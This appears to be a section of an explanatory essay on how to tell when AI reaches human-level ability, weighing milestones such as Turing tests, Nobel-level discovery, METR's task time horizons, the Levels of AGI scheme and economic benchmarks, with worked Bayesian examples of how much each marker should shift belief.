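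Meeting all four conditions at once is hard, because an achievement that only a general system could manage is usually too difficult for many general systems and tends to come late. The ratings below are rough judgements based on how AI systems have done so far.

| Marker | Hard without general ability | Likely with general ability | Early enough | Rule fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (short Turing test) | Poor | Good | Good | Fair |
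| Abstract concepts (unfamiliar puzzles and games) | Fair | Good | Good | Good |
| Creativity | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Nobel-level discovery | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair |

Conversation gets only a fair rating for its rule because the pass mark is clear but nobody settled how long the test should last. Creativity gets a middling rating on most conditions because the word covers both a good limerick and a new theory of gravity. Nobel-level discovery is rated "good" only when the machine works largely alone, since otherwise the general ability may belong to the people who help it. King's rules define what such a discovery requires, but its importance may take decades to become clear.

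Minsky's marker of common sense could be a better measure than any of these if researchers tested it with physical tasks in unfamiliar places. Second Thoughts proposed about ten milestones and concluded that only two seemed to meet all its criteria. These were a top score in the Putnam university mathematics competition and doing the laundry in a stranger's house, which requires the kind of common sense Minsky had in mind. AI has since gone far beyond competition mathematics, but robots can't yet be trusted to do a stranger's laundry. The drawback of such a test is that a robot able to cope with any home might arrive too late to serve as a warning.

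### How much a marker should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief in light of new evidence, applies to a marker's absence as well as its appearance. In an invented example, an observer gives a 30% chance that human-level AI is near and plans to watch for a marker over the next year. Out of 1,000 possible futures, she would expect human-level AI to be near in 300 and not in the other 700.

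Suppose she watches for a fairly easy marker, with an 80% chance of appearing if human-level AI is near and a 40% chance if it isn't. It appears in 240 of the 300 futures where human-level AI is near and in 280 of the 700 where it isn't. If she sees it, the chance that human-level AI is near is 240 out of 520, or 46%. If she doesn't see it, the chance is 60 out of 480, or about 13%.

A very hard marker might have a 30% chance of appearing if human-level AI is near and a 3% chance if it isn't. It would then appear in 90 of the 300 futures where human-level AI is near and 21 of the 700 where it isn't.

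| | Easier marker | Very hard marker |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of appearing if human-level AI is near | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of appearing if it isn't | 40% | 3% |
| Belief before | 30% | 30% |
| Belief if the marker appears | 46% | 81% |
| Belief if the marker doesn't appear | about 13% | 24% |

The very hard marker is far more convincing when it appears, but the observer learns little from its absence. It is missing from 889 of the 1,000 futures, so the observer should expect not to see it. By this reasoning, the fact that no machine has matched Einstein is a poor argument that human-level AI is far away.

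The 81% depends heavily on the assumption that lesser systems would produce the marker 3% of the time, a figure nobody can look up. If the true rate were 15%, seeing the marker would raise the observer's belief only to 46%, the same as for the easier marker.

She also can't treat several markers as independent. Developers reached conversation, schoolwork and advanced mathematics by improving the same kind of model, so each success made the next less surprising. Two easier markers that each double the odds would raise her estimate from 30% to 63% if they were independent, but related markers should raise it by less.

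### Almost nobody could pass the Einstein test

Many objections to these markers amount to disputing one of the numbers in the example. One objection is that the Einstein test can't be necessary for human-level ability, because almost everyone would fail it, including nearly all working physicists.

That is a good reason not to use the test as a definition, but a marker can be strong evidence without being necessary. The 30% figure in the example already allows for general systems that never make a great discovery.

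Failure would also be more informative if many copies of the system had tried. A company with one human-level system could run thousands of copies, and humanity found relativity with enough people working on physics. If thousands of copies worked for years on the evidence available in 1905 without finding relativity, that would count against the system much more than one failed attempt. It would still count for less than the failure of thousands of physicists, because copies of a model tend to have the same ideas.

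### Another route to the same result

A narrow system may reach a marker by a method that is useless for other tasks. According to Second Thoughts, people chose chess as a stand-in for reasoning because it is easy to score. It is easy to score because everything relevant is on the board, which also made it possible for a program to win by searching through moves. A bar exam, used as a stand-in for practising law, has the same weakness because each question includes all the facts a candidate needs.

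The remedy is to judge the system as well as the result. Second Thoughts would not count a discovery by a specialised program such as AlphaFold. In 2022 Gary Marcus similarly proposed five tasks that no single trick would solve: following a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. By autumn 2026 AI systems were producing machine-checked versions of major proofs, but the best general models still had trouble picking up a pot.

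The Riemann proof is better evidence of general intelligence than Deep Blue's victory, because the model that helped with it can also hold a conversation and write software. But a general model can still be better at some subjects than others. As Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains, trial-and-error training has driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. This training is harder to use for choices such as which research direction to pursue. Success in mathematics may therefore overstate what the same model can do in subjects where answers are harder to check.

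### Luck and selection

A single success may be a fluke, or the only one of many attempts that anyone heard about. Suppose the very hard marker's 3% and 30% apply to each attempt, and 20 teams try independently. If human-level AI is not near, the chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. If it is near, success is almost certain. Someone who hears only that a team succeeded should then raise her belief that human-level AI is near from 30% to about 48%, rather than to 81%.

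Repeated success in different fields is the best answer to this objection. Second Thoughts would treat the first few discoveries with caution, but a series of them across several domains as strong evidence. The hundreds of open problems that AI solved in autumn 2026 rule out luck in mathematics. They don't show how often the models succeed, which depends on how many problems the companies tried, and they provide little evidence about biology.

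### When the bar moves

Second Thoughts describes a cycle that has repeated since the early days of AI. Somebody proposes a test that no mechanical method seems able to pass. A programmer then writes a program that passes it. Once people understand the program, they decide that the test never required intelligence, and others accuse them of moving the goalposts.

Some of this discounting is reasonable. Before a program passes, an observer has to guess how often lesser systems would succeed, and she may later learn from how the program works that her guess was too low. If the right figure was 15% rather than 3%, she should lower her belief from 81% to 46%. People learned something similar when GPT-4.5's Turing test results turned out to depend heavily on its persona.

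It is unreasonable to discount an achievement merely because somebody can explain it. A complete account of how neurons produce thought wouldn't show that people can't think. It is fairer to ask whether the method works on other problems. Deep Blue's search didn't help with conversation or science, whereas the training behind language models has helped with both. A critic who dismisses a system's success at a milestone should be able to say which of their estimates changed and what evidence changed it.

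It helps to write down the rule first, as Metaculus does. One of its forecasting questions about AGI requires an AI to do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and may send images and sound
- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions
- score at least 75% in every subject of a large set of exam questions, and 90% on average
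- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer

With a fixed rule, nobody can quietly drop the model car once a chatbot has passed the exams. The rule's weakness is that it also preserves its writers' ideas about what is difficult. The exam questions look easy for the models of late 2026, but the car would still be a serious test for a robot.

### Markers that arrive too late

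AI may meet a demanding marker only after it has had the effects that people wanted to be warned about. One such effect is AI speeding up AI research, since each improvement could make the next come sooner.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, looked for this effect inside Anthropic and published its findings on November 5, 2026, about two weeks before the announcement of the Riemann proof. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic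 in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions and says that much of the redacted material could support more than one interpretation.

If METR is right, a Nobel-level discovery came too late to serve as an early warning, so a warning has to come from something easier. OpenAI's o3 did better than the average person on the original ARC puzzles at the end of 2024, almost two years before the Riemann proof. That result alone was much weaker evidence, but it left far more time to prepare.

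### Levels instead of a finishing line

Some researchers think it is better to stop looking for single achievements. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates how well a system performs separately from the range of tasks it can do. The examples in the table are the paper's own and date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
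| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Winograd's blocks program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | Top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | Top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

Under this scheme, winning at chess raises a system's narrow rating but leaves its general rating unchanged. A general rating at a given level requires that level of performance on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rating depends on what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Morris and colleagues also note that it is easier to show that a system falls short of a level than to show that it has reached one. A few tasks that people can typically do and the system can't are enough to rule out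 a level, but no list of passed tests could cover every task.

They deliberately propose no benchmark, and they leave open which tasks to include and how many a system must pass. A system could also pass "most tasks" and still have serious gaps of the kind that worry Hassabis. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a further criticism from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, that the scheme has no category between narrow and general. Their own scale, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five steps, and an agent reaches the fourth when it can operate successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains.

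Burnell and colleagues would reveal hidden gaps by profiling each system across ten faculties. For each faculty, they would measure the share of people the system outperforms, using private tasks to keep the answers out of training data. The profile would show a weak memory even if the system reasoned well. They leave out creativity because they doubt anyone can isolate it and score it objectively, but they would test related abilities, such as producing many distinct ideas.

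A profile is a good way to find out whether a machine matches ordinary people, but it is much less informative about great discoveries. Even the 99th percentile marks only the top one in a hundred people, while Einstein was one of well over a billion people alive when he wrote his 1905 papers.

### An artificial scientist

*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) defines AGI as a system that can adapt at least as generally as a human scientist. Such a system would choose priorities, then plan and carry out useful experiments. It would therefore need its own motives, the ability to learn cause and effect, and a sense of when to stop exploring and use what it knows.

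This shifts attention from a scientist's best result to everyday scientific work, which thousands of competent researchers do without winning a prize. Under Bennett's definition, a system is also more adaptable if it learns from ten experiments rather than ten thousand, or if it uses less energy. The Riemann proof doesn't show how many experiments a system needs to learn or how much energy it uses.

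Bennett's way of comparing systems is harder to apply. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and some more. A language model can prove theorems that a child can't, but the child can get dressed and the model can't, so neither is more adaptable than the other. Current AI systems usually have uneven abilities like these. Bennett's survey also sets no pass mark, so "artificial scientist" describes a goal well but isn't yet a test.

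### The length of tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. METR measures length by the time a human expert needs, which is usually much longer than the agent takes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

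chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

This measure shows a trend, which a single yes-or-no achievement cannot. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November it was about a human work week and was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a full work year in about 20 months.

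The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. Cotra gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, because METR had few tasks hard enough to challenge it. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that plausible errors in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Better data would be expensive, because someone has to work for a month to time a single one-month task.

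The same proportional increase in task length can also require different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the AIs. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

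METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of a particular workplace, and have results that a computer can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated to METR's scale with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's work. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, but OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

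METR has also begun to test judgement, adding more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks come closer than the coding ones to the judgement that Shalyt and colleagues think great science requires, but people have to score the results, so trends will be harder to establish.

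### Money and jobs

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that works largely on its own and outperforms people at most economically valuable work. An economic measure covers thousands of different tasks, so a single brilliant proof would barely affect it. Paying customers also have a reason to notice bad results.

Morris and colleagues point out that some intelligent behaviour, such as comforting a friend, has no clear price. Economic value also depends on whether anyone uses the system. A machine might be able to do a doctor's job years before the law allowed it to, so economic figures would understate its ability. They could also overstate it for a while if companies replaced staff too soon.

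Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a more direct test, in which an AI receives $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. That would require a series of decisions in the real world, but an AI could also pass by luck. A program that staked everything on one fair bet paying ten times the stake would pass one time in ten without any business sense. The test would need many repetitions and a rule against fraud.

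A subtler problem is that work changes as AI improves. Many software projects keep a public list of bugs and requests, and Second Thoughts considered measuring progress by the share that an AI could resolve. But once AI can fix a certain kind of bug, people will use it to clear those bugs from the list. The share of the remaining items that AI can handle would stay close to zero, however good it became. A better measure would be the share of completed items that AI had resolved without human help. That could be used to estimate how much work AI was doing across the economy, but not how capable any one new system was.
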